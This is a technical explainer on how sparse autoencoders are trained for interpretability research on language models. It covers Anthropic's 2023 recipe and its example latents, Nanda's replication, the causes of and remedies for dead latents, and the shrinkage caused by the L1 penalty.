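The autoencoder subtracts a learned bias from each activation vector before encoding and adds it back after decoding. ReLU activations are never negative, so their average is well above zero, and the subtraction lets the encoder work with departures from a typical value. The team added the bias because the autoencoder failed to produce the bounce without it on toy problems whose data had an offset. Training starts with the bias at the geometric median of the data, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors.

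The encoder and decoder have separate weights, whereas Cunningham's team used the same weights for both. Separate weights help when features have similar directions. Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and only the first is present, at strength 1. If the encoder uses these same directions, the two latents have values of 1 and 0.8, though the second should be 0. A bias of −0.8 would turn the second latent off, but would also reduce its value to 0.2 when its own feature is present. With the encoder directions (1, −1.33) and (0, 1.67), the values are 1 and 0 when only the first feature is present, and 0 and 1 when only the second is. These encoder directions are further apart than the feature directions. With more features than dimensions, no choice of encoder directions can cancel every overlap, but Bricken and colleagues found the same pattern in their trained autoencoders.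 Three latents for different kinds of base64 text had similar decoder directions, but their encoder directions leaned away from each other.

The team trained the autoencoder on each activation vector only once and shuffled the vectors so that each batch came from many different passages. Repeated data and too many tokens from one passage both seemed to increase the number of dead latents. The team also restarted latents that died during training.

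The last part corrects a conflict between the optimiser and the rule that every decoder direction d has length 1. At first, the team simply rescaled each direction after every training step. Part of the gradient g only lengthens or shortens d, and rescaling immediately undoes its effect. But the optimiser, Adam, sets its step sizes from running averages of past gradients, and those averages still included the useless part. The team therefore removed it before each step:

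g′ = g − (g·d)d

The bracket measures how far g points along d, and the subtraction leaves only the part of g at right angles to d, which rotates d. Bricken and colleagues report a "small but real" reduction in loss.

"Towards Monosemanticity" reports no rigorous ablations, experiments that remove one part of the method at a time to measure what it contributes, so readers can't tell how much each part matters. The paper offers intuition and anecdotal evidence instead, because the researchers made their changes at different stages and the parts can affect each other.

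In *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* (2023), Arthur Conmy tested some parts of Anthropic's recipe on another one-layer model. The size of the dictionary mattered most, followed by restarting dead latents in Anthropic's way rather than with fresh random weights. Lowering the learning rate after each restart and then raising it again, which is not in Anthropic's recipe, also helped. Shuffling seemed not to matter, and three runs without it did slightly better than the rest. This was a quick test in which most runs used only about 245 million tokens, and Conmy looked at L0 and downstream loss without checking whether the latents made sense.

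Anthropic, too, soon dropped parts of the recipe. By April 2024, it had abandoned the subtracted bias, the fixed length of decoder directions and the restarts, but kept separate weights and shuffling. The 2023 fixes worked together well enough, but the team later found combinations that worked better.

### Four latents in detail

Bricken and colleagues began with latents for Arabic script, DNA sequences, base64 and Hebrew. They chose these because a computer can recognise each kind of text from its characters, which made it possible to check the latents on millions of tokens. For each kind, they scored a piece of text s by

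log( P(s | kind) / P(s) )

"Towards Monosemanticity" compares how likely a string is if it belongs to a given kind of text, such as DNA, with how likely it is in general. For DNA, the paper treats each letter as a random choice among A, C, G and T, so a string of six letters has probability (1/4)⁶, or 1 in 4,096. If the same string consists of two tokens that each make up one in 100,000 tokens of ordinary text, its general probability is about 1 in 10 billion, so it is about 2.4 million times as likely under the DNA hypothesis. For Arabic and Hebrew, the paper uses Unicode, the standard that gives each script its own ranges of characters.

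Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic latent is active. That share is 25% at the lowest activations and 98% at the highest, so weak activations are much less reliable evidence of Arabic script than strong ones. Across 40 million tokens, the latent's activation had a correlation of 0.74 with the Arabic score.

The latent is also inactive on some Arabic text, including several examples of the prefix "al-" ("the"), where another Arabic latent is active instead. When the model splits one Arabic character into two tokens, the main latent is active only on the second. The dictionary therefore covers Arabic with several latents, and monitoring only the main one would miss part of it.

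The team then checked whether the model uses the latent. Subtracting its contribution from the MLP activations made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. They also gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the latent at its highest observed value, and the model's continuations changed to fit the latent's interpretation. These effects are stronger evidence than the latent's activations alone, because the autoencoder trains only on the MLP activations, not on what the model does with them.

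No single neuron responds to Arabic as the latent does. The team checked the 20 texts that most strongly activate each neuron and found Arabic in only one text, for one neuron. The neuron whose activity best matches the latent's responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The latent's direction is spread over many neurons. At least 27 have weights of 0.1 or more in magnitude, and the three largest weights are all negative.

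Finally, the team trained a second transformer from a different random starting point, trained a dictionary on it, and looked for the latent there whose activity best matched each of the four:

| Latent | Correlation with the character-based score | Correlation with its match in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| DNA | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| Hebrew | 0.55 | 0.92 |

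The figure for base64 is low mostly because the score also counts hexadecimal numbers, which have a separate latent in the dictionary. The features match closely between models, and Bricken and colleagues took this as a sign that they exist beyond a single model.

All four are favourable cases, as the team said. The typical latent had a correlation of 0.72 with its best match in the second model, compared with 0.46 for the typical neuron. Character-based scores can't test most latents. The July 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* notes that these scores don't extend to more sophisticated concepts, and describes asking Claude to rate how relevant a concept is to each text instead.

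Later work found less agreement between dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations, changing only the random starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of a single latent in the other autoencoder. With 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. Smaller dictionaries shared more, and so did autoencoders that use a ReLU and an L1 penalty, as Anthropic's did. The conditions of the 2023 experiments therefore favoured finding the same latents twice. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the latents that recur carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, which suggests that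 the most useful part of a dictionary is also the most reproducible.

### Ratings of ordinary latents

To find out whether ordinary latents were as clear as the Arabic one, Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, rated 162 latents and neurons without being told which were which. Many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning in the texts that activate them most, so he rated examples from across the whole range of activation, 412 sets in all. The 14-point scale covered his confidence in an interpretation, how well it fitted both the active tokens and the tokens made more likely, and how specific it was. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not even guess what the neuron stood for.

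The gap is large enough to show that the latents were clearer, even with one rater and a small sample. The exact numbers are less reliable because the rater, Jermyn, was a core contributor to the paper and could probably recognise an unlabelled neuron when it responded to a jumble of languages and code.

For larger samples, the team used automated interpretability with Claude 2, Anthropic's language model at the time. Claude described each latent or neuron from 49 examples and predicted its activations on 60 new ones. Its predictions were significantly better for latents than for neurons. The team also asked Claude to judge from the description which tokens a latent or neuron makes more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

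The activation scores depend heavily on how the examples are weighted. Most latents are active on between one token in a thousand and one in a million, so the team included many examples where they are active. When it weighted the examples to match ordinary text, many latents scored close to zero. Even a good description can score poorly under this weighting. If a latent is active on one token in 100,000 and its description wrongly matches one token in 1,000, there are 100 false alarms for every real activation. Latents from a model with shuffled weights had a higher median activation score than those from the original model.

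A dictionary with good latents could still leave out much of what the MLP block does. The 4,096-latent dictionary recovered 79% of the block's contribution, measured by downstream loss, and the largest recovered 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues note that a new transformer trained with a small MLP block could reach similarly high figures. Most of the block's benefit therefore seems to come from a fairly small part of what it computes.

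### Neel Nanda's replication

Anthropic had discussed early results with outside researchers and invited them to comment on the paper. One of them, Neel Nanda, repeated the central experiment and described it in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023). He trained an autoencoder with 16,384 latents on the activations of the 2,048 neurons in a public one-layer language model. Training on 2 billion tokens took about 12 hours on one A6000 graphics card.

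The main result held up. The autoencoder recovered 92% of the loss, though replacing the MLP block's output with a constant average already recovered 25%. Excluding latents that were hardly ever active, six of the first eight that Nanda examined seemed interpretable. One responded to headlines and other text in title case, and another responded to phrases like "and I" and made "'ll" more likely to come next. Eight is a very small sample, and Nanda did not claim to have studied it rigorously. About 60% of the latents belonged to the ultralow-density cluster, compared with 7% in Anthropic's 4,096-latent dictionary.

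Nanda's measurements support two of Anthropic's claims. The typical latent's encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so the autoencoder used its separate weights to learn different directions. About 92% of latents were spread over many neurons and only 4% were mostly explained by a single one, so the Arabic latent was typical in being spread over many neurons.

The replication also revealed an inefficiency in training the autoencoder on MLP activations. The MLP block has 2,048 neurons but writes its result to a residual stream of 512 dimensions. Three quarters of the dimensions in its activations therefore cannot affect anything that follows, yet the autoencoder is still trained to reconstruct them. The same proportion applies to Anthropic's model, which has 512 neurons and a residual stream of 128 dimensions. Training on the block's output would avoid this and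 make the autoencoder four times smaller for the same number of latents.

Nanda's first few attempts failed because the L1 penalty was too strong and killed almost every latent. Nanda lacked the storage to save and shuffle 2 billion activation vectors, so the code kept a smaller pool and refilled it whenever it was half empty. The code also had a bug. It removed the part of the gradient that lengthens decoder directions, but never reset their length to 1. The lengths could therefore drift, because a step at right angles to a vector still makes it slightly longer. The experiment worked despite the bug and a simpler way of restarting latents.

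One person with one graphics card could reproduce the central finding soon after publication, though that person was an expert who had advice from Anthropic's team. Even so, finding a method that worked had clearly taken much more effort than applying it to a small model.

### Where the labour went

*Towards Monosemanticity* has 24 authors, compared with five for the paper by Cunningham's team. A statement at the end describes what each of them did, starting with infrastructure, tools and core algorithms. Adly Templeton, Trenton Bricken, Tom Henighan and Tristan Hume built and maintained the basic software. Templeton, Bricken and Tom Conerly did the engineering needed to train on so many tokens. Others made tools for training very small language models, imported the Pile, collected the data for the visualisations and built the interface for browsing latents.

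Bricken was the first to implement sparse autoencoders at Anthropic and argued for using them. He and Templeton then spent a long time testing settings and adjusting the method, and the other authors write that it is hard to convey how much work this took. They also credit work that led to negative results, such as Brian Chen's experiments with sparse models, and the early tests on toy problems that showed the team what could go wrong.

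The record of the work is useful evidence, though it lists tasks rather than hours. Much of the work was engineering and repeated adjustment. But the engineering is hard to separate from the research, because the same people often did both, and changes like the separate encoder weights came from looking closely at what the trained autoencoders were doing. The basic idea took up a small share of the effort and was not Anthropic's alone. Bricken and colleagues credit Sharkey's team with concentrating on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was still treating them as one of several options.

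The paper predicts that the balance would shift further towards engineering. Its example is an MLP layer with 10,000 neurons and a dictionary 100 times that size. This gives 1 million latents, each with an encoder direction and a decoder direction of 10,000 numbers:

2 × 1,000,000 × 10,000 = 20 billion parameters

That is about 150 times the size of the team's largest autoencoder, for one layer of one model. Many features would also be rare, so the autoencoder might need much of the model's training text. Bricken and colleagues thought the autoencoder could cost more to train than the model. They saw an advantage in this, because much of the research would depend on "a difficult engineering and scaling problem", and leading AI laboratories are good at those.

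The paper raises questions that scale was not expected to settle: how to recognise a good feature, whether there is a correct number of features, and how to get from a list of features to an understanding of the whole model. Some of the obvious tests were also too expensive. One would be to replace every latent's activations with those Claude predicts from the latent's description, and see how well the model still works. For 100,000 latents and a single passage of 4,096 tokens, the estimated cost was $12,500 to $25,000.

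The team could start training larger autoencoders at once. By January 2024, Anthropic had found interpretable latents in an 8-layer model and had begun to train autoencoders on models with billions of parameters. Some latents in these larger models responded to a concept, such as uniqueness, across many languages.

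## Dead latents and the attempts to prevent them

Dead latents never activate, so they reduce the number of features a dictionary can represent. If 70% of 32,000 latents are dead, the dictionary can represent at most 9,600 features, yet it takes as much memory as one without dead latents and nearly as much computation. Larger dictionaries also tend to lose a larger share of their latents. Between October 2023 and June 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI tried five remedies, mostly without knowing why latents died. Several explanations followed in 2026.

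### Why a dead latent stays dead

Call the value that enters a latent's ReLU its pre-activation, zᵢ, and the value that comes out its activation, fᵢ. Let e = x − x̂ be the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to rebuild, and dᵢ the latent's decoder direction. With the standard loss, the gradients are

for dᵢ: −2fᵢe

for zᵢ: −2(dᵢ·e) + λ if zᵢ > 0, and 0 otherwise

A latent whose pre-activation is negative on every input has fᵢ = 0, so both gradients are always zero. Its encoder weights and its own bias receive their gradients through zᵢ, so they don't change either. It can become active again only if something it shares with other latents changes, such as the bias that the autoencoder subtracts from every input.

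The gradient for zᵢ also shows how a live latent dies. Training lowers an activation whenever this gradient is positive, which happens when dᵢ·e, the overlap between the latent's direction and the error, is less than λ/2. If λ is 0.5 and dᵢ·e is 0.1, the gradient is −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3, so the update weakens the latent on that input. A latent that never reduces the error much gets weaker each time it fires, until it stops firing. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost any error, so many latents start training with an overlap below λ/2.

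Bricken and colleagues found that the number of dead latents also depended on the optimiser and rose with higher learning rates, smaller batches and longer training.

### Resampling

Their remedy in 2023 was to replace dead latents during training, a procedure they called resampling:

1. After 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 training steps, find the latents that have not fired in the previous 12,500 steps.
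2. Compute the autoencoder's loss on 819,200 random activation vectors.
3. Give each vector a chance of selection proportional to the square of its loss.
4. For each dead latent, draw one vector, scale it to length 1 and make it the latent's new decoder direction.
5. Point the latent's encoder weights the same way, with 0.2 times the average length for live latents, and set its bias to zero.
6. Reset the optimiser's running averages for every weight and bias that has changed.

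Each step used 8,192 vectors, so a latent counted as dead if it had not activated for about 102 million tokens. All four checkpoints came in the first 100,000 steps of a 1-million-step run.

Squaring the loss concentrates the new latents on the inputs that the autoencoder reconstructs worst. An input with three times the loss of another is nine times as likely to be copied into a new latent. The factor of 0.2 limits how much a new latent disturbs the rest of the dictionary. With encoder weights of normal length, it would fire strongly on every input similar to the one it copied, including inputs that other latents already reconstruct well. Adam's running averages must be reset because they were computed from the gradients of the old latent.

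The procedure gave a lower loss and more latents that were probably interpretable than either no resampling or fresh random weights. But the loss still jumped after each checkpoint, and resampling too often made training diverge. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) still uses a resampling rule.

### Latents that are almost dead

Counting only the latents that never fire understates how many are wasted. In one dictionary that Bricken and colleagues plotted, latents in the more active group typically fired on about one token in 100,000. Those in the ultralow-density cluster typically fired on about one in 10 million, and almost none of them were interpretable. With longer training, more of the latents in this cluster stopped firing altogether.

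In Neel Nanda's replication, the latents in this cluster had nearly identical encoder directions, although their decoder directions were not nearly identical. On one input, 95% of these latents fired at once. The same encoder direction appeared when he trained again from different random weights. He could not interpret this direction, and when he forced the autoencoder to avoid it, a new cluster formed around another one.

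In February 2024, Anthropic proposed an explanation. A few of the model's neurons are weakly active across the whole dataset, and the latents in the cluster put almost all their encoder weight on these neurons. The autoencoder subtracts a learned bias from its input. Suppose a neuron's activation is nearly always close to 0 and the bias for it is 0.1. The encoder then receives −0.1 on almost every input, so a weight of 2 on this neuron lowers the latent's pre-activation by 0.2, just as a lower bias would. When gradient descent reduces a latent's activation, it therefore changes these weights as well as the latent's own bias. Latents that never learn a useful decoder direction are all pushed down in this way, so they end up with the same encoder direction.

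If this is right, the mysterious direction is a side effect of the L1 penalty, which kills latents before they learn to represent anything useful. The account fits what Nanda saw, and Anthropic confirmed some of its implications on larger models. It also suggested a different kind of remedy, stopping the penalty from acting so early.

### Ghost gradients and the penalty warm-up

Anthropic had already announced a replacement for resampling, called ghost gradients, in January 2024. Resampling changes a dead latent abruptly, whereas ghost gradients give it an artificial gradient at every step until it revives. A latent counts as dead after 2 million tokens without firing. The autoencoder first runs as usual, leaving an error e. It then runs again with only the dead latents, using the exponential function in place of the ReLU. The method scales their combined output to half the length of e and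 measures the squared difference between the two. It then rescales this difference to the size of the ordinary reconstruction error and adds it to the loss. Both scale factors are treated as constants during training, so the latents can't reduce the loss by changing them.

The exponential is always positive and increasing, so it passes on a gradient even when the pre-activation is far below zero. The halving makes the dead latents' output smaller than the error they are trained to match, so the gradient tends to push their pre-activations up.

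On one-layer models, ghost gradients left very few dead latents, often none. The autoencoders did as well as or better than resampled ones with the same number of live latents. Ghost gradients roughly doubled the compute needed for training, but Anthropic argued that they could still save compute overall, because very large autoencoders could easily have more than 50% dead latents even with resampling. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of latents. If half the latents in a resampled dictionary of 2 million die, training it takes about as much compute as training a dictionary of 1 million with ghost gradients, and both end up with 1 million live latents. If more than half die, ghost gradients take less compute for the same number of live latents.

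A month later, Anthropic reported that a bug in its code had treated every latent as dead at the start of training. Fixing the bug made the training loss *worse*. Ghost gradients had also made little difference in initial experiments on larger models, and the team admitted that it didn't understand well when or why they helped. In notes later added to both updates, Anthropic said that its views had changed again in March.

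Anthropic's April 2024 recipe, published on the Transformer Circuits Thread, used neither resampling nor ghost gradients. Instead, it increases the coefficient λ of the L1 penalty linearly from zero to its final value over the first 5% of training, or 10,000 steps in a default run of 200,000. This lets latents learn useful directions while the penalty is still weak. Fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, so neither of the older methods was needed. The gradual increase adds no computation and follows from the February diagnosis.

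### OpenAI's two fixes

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI met the same problem in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Their autoencoders use TopK, which keeps only the k largest latent activations on each token, so there is no L1 penalty to warm up. Latents can still die if they never make it into the top k. Without any remedy, up to 90% died in a dictionary of 2 million latents trained on GPT-2 small. With 32 latents active on each token, the average latent in that dictionary could fire on only about one token in 60,000.

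One of their two fixes is to initialize each latent's encoder weights parallel to its decoder direction. Training can then change the two separately, whereas the autoencoders of Cunningham's team keep them equal throughout. The fix probably works because it makes every latent somewhat useful from the start. An input that activates a latent must overlap with its encoder direction, and so also with the direction the latent writes back. If the two directions were random and unrelated, the latent's contribution to the reconstruction would have nothing to do with the input that activated it, and training would suppress the latent. Anthropic's April recipe independently included the same initialization.

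Their other fix is an auxiliary loss called AuxK. It resembles ghost gradients but is simpler. A latent counts as dead after 10 million tokens without firing. On each input, the 512 dead latents with the largest pre-activations try to rebuild the error that the live ones left behind:

e = x − x̂

ê = W_dec z_dead

L_aux = ‖e − ê‖²

total loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + L_aux/32

Here z_dead holds the activations of those 512 latents and zeros everywhere else. The weight of 1/32 keeps the auxiliary task from interfering with the main one. AuxK adds about 10% to the computation, compared with 100% for ghost gradients, because the encoder has already calculated the dead latents' pre-activations. In very large runs, the auxiliary loss was occasionally NaN, and the researchers then set it to zero to keep the run from collapsing.

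When Gao and colleagues tested the remedies separately on the 2-million-latent dictionary, AuxK and the matched start together accounted for most of the reduction in dead latents. With either or both, their number rose sharply early in training and then generally fell. The matched start also lowered the reconstruction error substantially. Scaling the encoder so that its first reconstructions had the right length either had no effect or made things slightly worse.

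The older remedies also worked for OpenAI. For comparison with its TopK autoencoders, the team trained ReLU autoencoders with resampling on GPT-2 small and with a penalty warm-up on the GPT-4 family. At sizes such as 32,768 and 131,072 latents, these generally had as few dead latents as the TopK autoencoders or fewer. AuxK and the matched start therefore helped mainly in much larger dictionaries.

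Resampling, ghost gradients and AuxK all direct dead latents towards whatever the live ones fail to reconstruct. Bricken and Templeton introduced this idea in 2023 with resampling. In 2024, ghost gradients made the method less abrupt, and AuxK then reduced the compute it required.

### Counting the live latents

In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, reported on three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. Their training followed the April recipe, but the share of dead latents rose steeply with size. OpenAI's largest dictionary, trained on GPT-4, lost far fewer:

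| Dictionary | Latents | Dead | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| Anthropic, 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Anthropic, 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |
| OpenAI, 16M | about 16 million | 7% | about 15 million |

Anthropic's dictionary of 34 million latents was eight times the size of its dictionary of 4 million but had only 4.3 times as many live latents. About 22 million of the 34 million were dead. OpenAI's dictionary had half as many latents in total but about 3 million more live ones.

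This is only a loose comparison. The language models differ, and Anthropic has not published the size of Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic's autoencoders work on the residual stream halfway through the model, while OpenAI's works five sixths of the way through. Anthropic used an L1 penalty, which left an average of fewer than 300 latents active per token, whereas OpenAI fixed the number in advance. The training data and training length also differed. However, both groups counted a latent as dead if it had not activated in 10 million tokens.

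The test can't distinguish a dead latent from one that fires very rarely. A latent that fires once in 20 million tokens on average has about a 61% chance of staying silent through a sample of 10 million. Some of the 22 million may therefore represent real but rare features, though nobody has shown how many. In OpenAI's dictionary, the test could also count useless latents as alive, because AuxK could keep them firing just often enough to pass. Gao and colleagues found no separate cluster of ultralow-density latents in their GPT-2 autoencoders, which is some evidence against this.

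The 65% share of dead latents is hard to attribute to any one omission. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic already used the penalty warm-up and the matched start, but nothing like AuxK. They also chose the length of training to minimize loss for a given amount of computation. Under this rule, the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps, so each latent in a larger dictionary got less data. They expected that better training could reduce the number of dead latents.

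### Activations with a large mean

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) show in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* that many latents can be dead before training begins, whereas the remedies of 2023 and 2024 treat dead latents as a problem that arises during training. They trained identical TopK autoencoders on different kinds of models. Almost no latents died on GPT-2, but 72% died on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. In ESM3, a protein model, the share ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the layer.

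In the layers where many latents die, a few dimensions of the activations have large values that hardly change from one input to the next. Suppose one dimension is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent with an encoder weight of +0.01 on the large dimension gets +10 from it on every input, and a latent with a weight of −0.01 gets −10. The other dimensions usually contribute too little to change the sign of the total, so the first latent always fires and the second never does.

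In general, let μ be the mean activation vector and σ the vector of standard deviations, one for each dimension. With the biases at zero, a latent's pre-activation splits into two parts:

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The w·μ part is a constant shift, and the rest is a signal that depends on the input. The severity of the problem is the ratio

γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖

The share of dead latents follows from γ in a few steps. If w is a random direction in d dimensions, the shift is roughly normally distributed across latents, with standard deviation ‖μ‖/√d. For a single latent, the signal is roughly normally distributed across inputs, with standard deviation ‖σ‖/√d. Among N inputs, the largest signal is about C standard deviations above zero, where C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 100,000 inputs, C is 4.26. A latent never fires if even the largest signal can't overcome its negative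 shift, which gives

P(dead) = Φ(−C/γ)

The share is Φ(−0.426), or about 33%, for γ = 10 and practically zero for γ = 1. It never exceeds half, however large γ becomes, because half of all random directions have a positive shift.

With TopK, a latent must also beat its competitors. When γ is large, the same k latents with the largest positive shifts win on nearly every input. Simon and colleagues derive the approximation Φ(t − C/γ), where t = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n) for n latents. With 8,192 latents and 64 active at a time, the two formulas give:

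| γ | Pre-activation never positive | Never among the top 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 10 | 33% | 98% |
| 20 | 42% | 99% |
| Very large | 50% | 99.2% |

These are the shares at the start of training, before any latent has changed. On artificial data, where the researchers could set γ, the observed shares closely matched the curve for permanently negative pre-activations. They then measured γ and the initial deaths for 454 combinations of model and layer, covering language, images, proteins and genomes. The rank correlation was 0.82 for latents that are never positive and 0.89 for those that never reach the top k. Ranking layers correctly is easier than predicting exact percentages, and the formula overestimated deaths in some layers, where unusually strong signals activated latents that it predicted would be dead. But the formula has no fitted constants, so the agreement is good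 evidence for the mechanism.

#### Slow recovery

Many of these latents revive during training. Those outcompeted by the dominant latents start to activate as the dominant ones shrink, which took about 200,000 steps in a test on artificial data with γ = 20. Those with permanently negative pre-activations revive only once the shared bias has learned μ, because subtracting the bias then removes the shift. When Simon and colleagues froze this bias, these latents never revived.

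The bias learns slowly because each update moves it by a small amount, however large the mean is. Encoder weights multiply the input, so a small change in them has a large effect when the input is large. Live latents therefore learn to reconstruct the mean before the bias does, which leaves less error to train the bias. At γ = 5, the bias had learned about 99% of the mean after 200,000 steps. After 2 million steps, it had learned only about 90% at γ = 20, and 75–90% of latents were still dead at γ = 30 or more.

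AuxK can't fix this because it applies a ReLU to the dead latents, so those with negative pre-activations get no gradient. It does help when the dominant latents shrink, which can push other latents' pre-activations below zero. AuxK keeps many of those latents alive. At moderate γ, this shrinkage accounts for a large share of the lasting deaths, but at high γ most of the dead latents were never alive.

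#### Centring the data

Subtracting the mean before training removes the shift. In practice, it is enough to initialise the shared bias at the centre of the data, which adds no computation during training. In one layer of ESM3 with γ of about 8, roughly 75% of latents were dead at the end of ordinary training and 25% with AuxK, while an autoencoder trained on centred data had almost none throughout. Simon and colleagues also checked for 187 known biological concepts and found that 2,048 latents with centring captured 100 of them, while 8,192 latents without it captured 73.

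Centring fails to prevent dead latents when the activations vary along too few directions. In Evo1, a model of genomes, four of the 4,096 principal components account for 99% of the variation. Only latents aligned with those four can become active, so even with centring, 73% were dead at the start of training and about 58% at the end. Rescaling the components to vary equally eliminated these dead latents. Latents can still die later if the learning rate or the sparsity penalty is too high.

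### Constraining and rescoring the encoder

Two more papers from 2026 trace dead latents to the encoder. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, start from the inner product of each latent's encoder weights and decoder direction. In ordinary autoencoders, this product is near 1 for many latents but near 0 for a substantial group, whose members tend to be uninterpretable.

A simple case shows why 1 is the right value. Suppose an input is 3d, where d is a decoder direction, and only this latent is active. Without biases, its activation is 3(w·d), so the copy is 3(w·d)d, which equals the input only if w·d = 1. Aligned training enforces this for every latent by calculating the encoder weights from a free vector a:

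w = a + d(1 − a·d)/‖d‖²

If d is (1, 0) and a is (0.3, 0.5), w becomes (1, 0.5). The rule doesn't constrain the part of w at right angles to d, so the encoder can still tell similar features apart. For example, the encoder directions (1, −1.33) and (0, 1.67) both satisfy the rule and separate the overlapping features (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). In effect, the method replaces OpenAI's matched start with a weaker condition that holds throughout training.

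With 4,096 latents and an L1 penalty, about 20% of latents died in ordinary training on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, but almost none died with the rule. The rule also improved reconstruction and made dictionaries trained from different random weights more similar. Brzozowski and Chung found comparable reductions in dead latents with TopK at about 65,000 latents. That is still far fewer than 16 million, and they tested only these two small language models.

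Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, change how the encoder scores its input. The usual inner product of encoder weights and activations grows with the length of the activation vector, which varies a lot between tokens. Yet most modern language models rescale this vector before each block reads it, so its length means little to them. With scores based on inner products, the longest vectors can take more than their share of active latents, and latents that respond to length crowd out those that respond to content. The researchers replace the inner product with

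s = eᵇ‖x‖ᵃ cos(x, w) + b_enc

where x has already had the shared bias subtracted, and a and b are learned. With a = 1 this is the old score, apart from a constant factor, and with a = 0 only direction counts. Take one token of length 10 with a cosine of 0.3 to a latent, and another of length 2 with a cosine of 0.9. The inner product gives scores of 3 and 1.8, so the worse match wins. In training on Qwen3-8B, a single shared a settled at about 0.26, which gives 0.55 and 1.08 before the constants. The researchers' preferred version lets a vary between latents, and it relies on length even less.

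Without AuxK, this version reduced the share of dead latents in Qwen3-8B from 78% to 28% at layer 27, but only from 83% to 72% at layer 18. On Gemma 2 2B, the dead share fell from 54–69%, depending on the layer, to almost zero. When Naihin and Stambler tripled the size of a standard dictionary, the dead share rose from 77% to 89%, so the larger dictionary had only about 40% more live latents.

With AuxK, neither kind of autoencoder had a significant number of dead latents, and both reconstructed the activations equally well. But when the researchers used the single best latent to detect a labelled concept, the autoencoder with the new score had an average accuracy of 81%, compared with 67% for the standard one. Most of the standard dictionary's live latents fired mainly on long vectors. Keeping latents alive doesn't guarantee that they represent anything useful, so the live counts for the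 large dictionaries of 2024 are upper limits on the number of useful features they found. The new score did worse at detecting sentiment, and it lost its advantage deep inside models that use an older kind of rescaling.

### What a known cause would have saved

Knowing about γ in 2023 would probably have saved Anthropic and OpenAI little work on language models. Simon and colleagues found that language models were the least affected, and they could train autoencoders without any dead latents on every language model they tried. Up to 90% of OpenAI's latents died on GPT-2, but the mean can't explain that loss because GPT-2 has a γ below 1. Both laboratories had also found the remedy by accident. Bricken and colleagues started the shared bias at the geometric median of the data, which centres the data, and Gao and colleagues copied them. Anthropic later stopped subtracting the bias, so a large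 mean may have killed some latents in Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries. But it can't explain why the share of dead latents rose from 2% to 65% across the three dictionaries, since all three decomposed the same activations and the formula for ReLU autoencoders doesn't depend on dictionary size.

Other causes also mattered in language models. Naihin and Stambler used both centring and the matched start, and still found 61–83% of latents dead on Qwen3-8B without AuxK. They trained those autoencoders on only 50 million tokens, and longer training might have revived some latents, as it did for Simon's group. Knowing why length distorts the competition might have led OpenAI to a better encoder, but AuxK already dealt with dead latents with 10% more computation.

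An earlier diagnosis would have been most useful at Anthropic in the winter of 2023–24. Within about three months, the team developed ghost gradients, found that a bug improved them and gave them up. By then the team had identified a cause of dead latents, and it replaced ghost gradients with a warm-up that addressed it. The γ analysis would have been more help to researchers who applied sparse autoencoders to proteins and images, where methods tuned on language models often left most of the dictionary dead.

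## From the L1 penalty to a fixed number of active latents

Besides killing some latents, the L1 penalty makes the surviving ones too weak, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose a feature is present with strength a, and a single latent with a decoder direction of length 1 represents it. The latent's best activation f minimises

(a − f)² + λf

The derivative, −2(a − f) + λ, is zero at f = a − λ/2. With a = 2 and λ = 0.5, the activation is 1.75. Lowering the activation from 2 to 1.75 adds 0.0625 to the reconstruction error but reduces the penalty by 0.125.

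Every activation loses the same λ/2, so weak features lose the largest share, and features weaker than λ/2 vanish. A penalty on L0 would instead charge a fixed price λ for each active latent, whatever its strength. The best activation for an active latent would then be a itself, and the latent should stay off only if the error from leaving it out, a², is less than λ. For λ = 0.5, the two penalties give:

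| True strength a | Activation under L1 | Activation under L0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 2 |

Researchers used L1 anyway because L0 gives no useful gradient. A small change in an activation almost never changes how many latents are active.

Statisticians already knew that an L1 penalty causes shrinkage. Robert Tibshirani introduced the Lasso, a form of regression with an L1 penalty, in 1996, and the S in its name stands for "shrinkage". Wright and Sharkey measured the effect on Pythia-70M in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (2024). In five of the six layers, the autoencoder's reconstructions were on average only 84–89% as long as the real activations.

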